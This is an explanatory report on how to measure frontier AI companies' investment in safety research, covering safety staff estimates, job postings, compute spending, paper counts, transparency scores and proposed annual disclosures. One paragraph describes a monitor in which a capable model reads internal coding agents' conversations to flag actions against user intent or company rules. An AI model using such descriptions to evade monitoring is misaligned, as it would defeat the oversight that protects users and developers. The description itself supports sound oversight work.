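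This percentage is far below the 17 percent safety share that Strauss and colleagues' fractional count gives for company papers on generative AI, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who don't write research papers. If a fifth of the employees were researchers, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would also make up 17 percent of researchers. If two fifths were researchers, the share would be about 8 percent. How closely the two measures agree depends on how many researchers the companies employ.

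Job vacancies are easier to observe. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* uses an AI agent to analyse the companies' career pages and treats job postings as statements about priorities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes a daily archive of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI in its data collection *Leading AI companies*.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety, but they report that OpenAI's 21 chip development vacancies were 3 percent of its total. That implies about 700 vacancies, with roughly 50 in research,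 and safety research would be some part of those 50.

Vacancies show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or might not exist yet. The share of vacancies that are for research can also fall while a company is hiring more researchers, if its hiring of salespeople grows faster.

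Job titles also don't always show whether a safety job involves research. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that AI companies were looking to strengthen their safety teams, with examples including a researcher on biological and chemical risks at OpenAI and safety analysts at Anthropic. The researcher might publish papers, but the analysts might never write one. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, groups safety and policy jobs together. Anyone using Epoch AI's archive should therefore read each advertisement to separate safety research from policy work and the day-to-day running of safeguards.

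### Computing power for safety

Salaries are only a small part of what frontier AI research costs. OpenAI advertised the biological and chemical risks job at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Even at the top of that range, 200 safety staff would cost $89 million a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing power at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $100 million a day. A company could therefore double or halve the resources behind its safety research without changing its headcount.

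Gan's model shows why the amount of computing power for safety research matters. It compares taking extra computing power for safety from capabilities research with taking it from customers, starting from a split of 50 percent for capabilities, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The risks and the 5 percent starting share are assumptions, so these results aren't evidence of what any company does.

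The share of computing power a company actually uses for safety research is hard to measure because the company can move the same chips between uses. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", according to Gan. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but a training run for a safety experiment may look much like any other.

The amount and the share can also move in opposite directions. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months. A company that cut safety's share from 5 to 3 percent over a year would therefore give safety 2.4 times as much computing power. Critics could then report that safety's share had fallen by two fifths while the company reported that its safety research had more than twice the resources, and both would be correct.

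An analyst also has to decide whether to include safeguards. In its answers to the index's survey, OpenAI described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. A highly capable model reads each agent's full conversation history and reports actions that may go against the user's intentions or company rules. Running this system takes computing power every day and makes the agents safer, but it isn't research and doesn't have to lead to any papers.

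Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown much faster than its number of safety papers. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, a roughly 90-fold increase. Anthropic's papers in the index rose less than threefold, from 7 in 2023 to a pace of about 19 a year in early 2026. If safety research kept the same share of the spending, spending on computing power per safety paper rose more than 30-fold.

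If a company's safety papers increase more slowly than its computing power, each paper may have become more expensive, since experiments on larger models cost more. Safety's share of spending could also have fallen, or more of the spending could have gone to work that didn't become a paper. The slower rise in papers is therefore weak evidence that the company has neglected safety. Studying a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily become more expensive at the same rate as training and serving it.

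Anthropic has started to release some information of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The company also plans to give several independent organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessors, so that they can monitor such measures. An outside check would make the figures much more useful than a company's own account alone.

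Measuring how much research AI does also matters for interpreting headcounts. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents do much of the work, a team of ten in 2026 may accomplish far more than a team of ten did in 2023. Papers per person could then rise even if the company put fewer people on safety.

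### Transparency scores

Transparency scores might show whether a company is publishing fewer papers because it has become more secretive or because it is doing less research. Scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models, fell in 2025. If a company also published fewer safety papers that year, growing secrecy would be a plausible explanation. But the index covers many kinds of information about models, so it can't show how much of its safety research a company publishes.

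The AI Safety Index has a similar limitation. The ten indicators in its information-sharing domain cover subjects such as the instructions companies give their models, incident reports, voluntary commitments and lobbying, but none measures how much of its research a company publishes. Google DeepMind's grade rose from C in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though its researchers had described tighter publication rules in 2025. A company can disclose more about its products and policies while publishing less of its research.

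The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence it uses, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practices. Analysts who count papers have the same problem. A transparency score may help explain a mismatch between a company's paper count and the size of its safety staff. But if the score and the paper count agree, that isn't independent evidence of effort, because both depend on what the company discloses.

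### OpenAI's papers, staff and promised computing power

OpenAI is the easiest company to examine because it has a paper count, an outside estimate of its safety staff, and a public pledge, made in 2023, of a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The last two rows of the table are rough illustrations that assume OpenAI's computing power has tripled every year since 2023, the rate at which Epoch AI says the company's spending is growing.

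| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers in the index | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 by May 31 |
| Estimated safety staff | – | – | – | About 200 in March |
| Total computing power, with 2023 as 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Entire pledge as a share of that total | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |

The pledge was for a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grows. Even if OpenAI had saved the whole amount for 2026, it would be less than 1 percent of that year's total under these assumptions. OpenAI may have given safety more than it promised, but the pledge was not for 20 percent of today's computing power.

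Dividing the 9 papers from 2025 by the estimated 200 staff gives roughly one paper for every 22 people. At the pace of early 2026, about 12 papers a year, the rate would be about one for every 17. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from the estimate of 373 leaves about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Those two companies published 29 papers in 2025, or about one for every six people.

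The gap is large, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers are less productive or that the company hides more. Papers per person combine two things that outsiders can't see separately:

papers per person = projects finished per person × publication rate

If OpenAI's 200 staff finished 20 projects in 2025, the 9 papers would be a publication rate of 45 percent, or about 23 percent if they finished 40. Several other explanations are possible, and an analyst could look for evidence of each.

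| Possible explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Many of the 200 run safeguards or test products | Team lists and job descriptions |
| The index missed some of OpenAI's research | A new search that includes its alignment blog |
| OpenAI's projects are larger | More authors and longer experiments per paper |
| Many staff are new and haven't finished a project | More papers per person a year or two later |
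| OpenAI withholds more research | A record of finished but unpublished projects |
| The staff estimate is wrong | A headcount from the company |

The first two explanations have some support. In the survey, OpenAI listed teams for preparedness, oversight, alignment evaluations and interpretability. Much of the testing these teams do may appear in system cards, which the index excludes. OpenAI also said it had sped up how it shares unfinished safety research through its alignment blog. The blog opened in December 2025, so it can explain little of the fall from 12 papers in 2024 to 9 in 2025, but it could explain some of the low count for 2026.

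No comparable staff estimate exists for earlier years, so paper counts alone can't show whether OpenAI's papers per person have risen or fallen. If the company had 100 safety staff in 2024, its 12 papers would have been one for every eight people, and the rate would have dropped sharply by 2025. If it had 260, the rate would have stayed about the same.

### The disclosures that would make the comparison sound

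Companies could make this comparison much more reliable without publishing any secret research. Each could report, once a year:

- how many full-time staff work mainly on safety research, and how many work on other research;
- how many work on running safeguards, testing products, and policy;
- how much computing power goes to safety research, other research, safeguards, and customers;
- how many safety projects and other research projects it finished, and how many of each it published.

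The number of finished projects is the most useful figure for interpreting paper counts, because it lets readers calculate the share of projects that were published. A company that reported 40 finished safety projects and 10 papers would show that it had published a quarter of them, even if it never described the other 30. The company would need a rule for what counts as a project, so that it couldn't raise the rate by leaving out abandoned experiments or combining several unpublished studies into one.

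Every company should use the same definition of safety research, with a separate category for work that also makes models more capable. If the definition changes, the company should recalculate earlier years, or readers will mistake the change for a trend, as they easily could with Z.ai's staff figures. Companies should count staff on the same date each year. They should report both the amount and the share of computing power that goes to safety research, measured over the whole year so that a burst of safety work before the reporting date doesn't distort the figures.

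Outside evaluators should check a sample of the projects and computing records. Anthropic's plan to give such evaluators inside access could allow this, if they may publish findings on safety research as well as on the pace of development. They would only need to disclose whether the company had put each project in the right category and reported its resources accurately, not what the project discovered.
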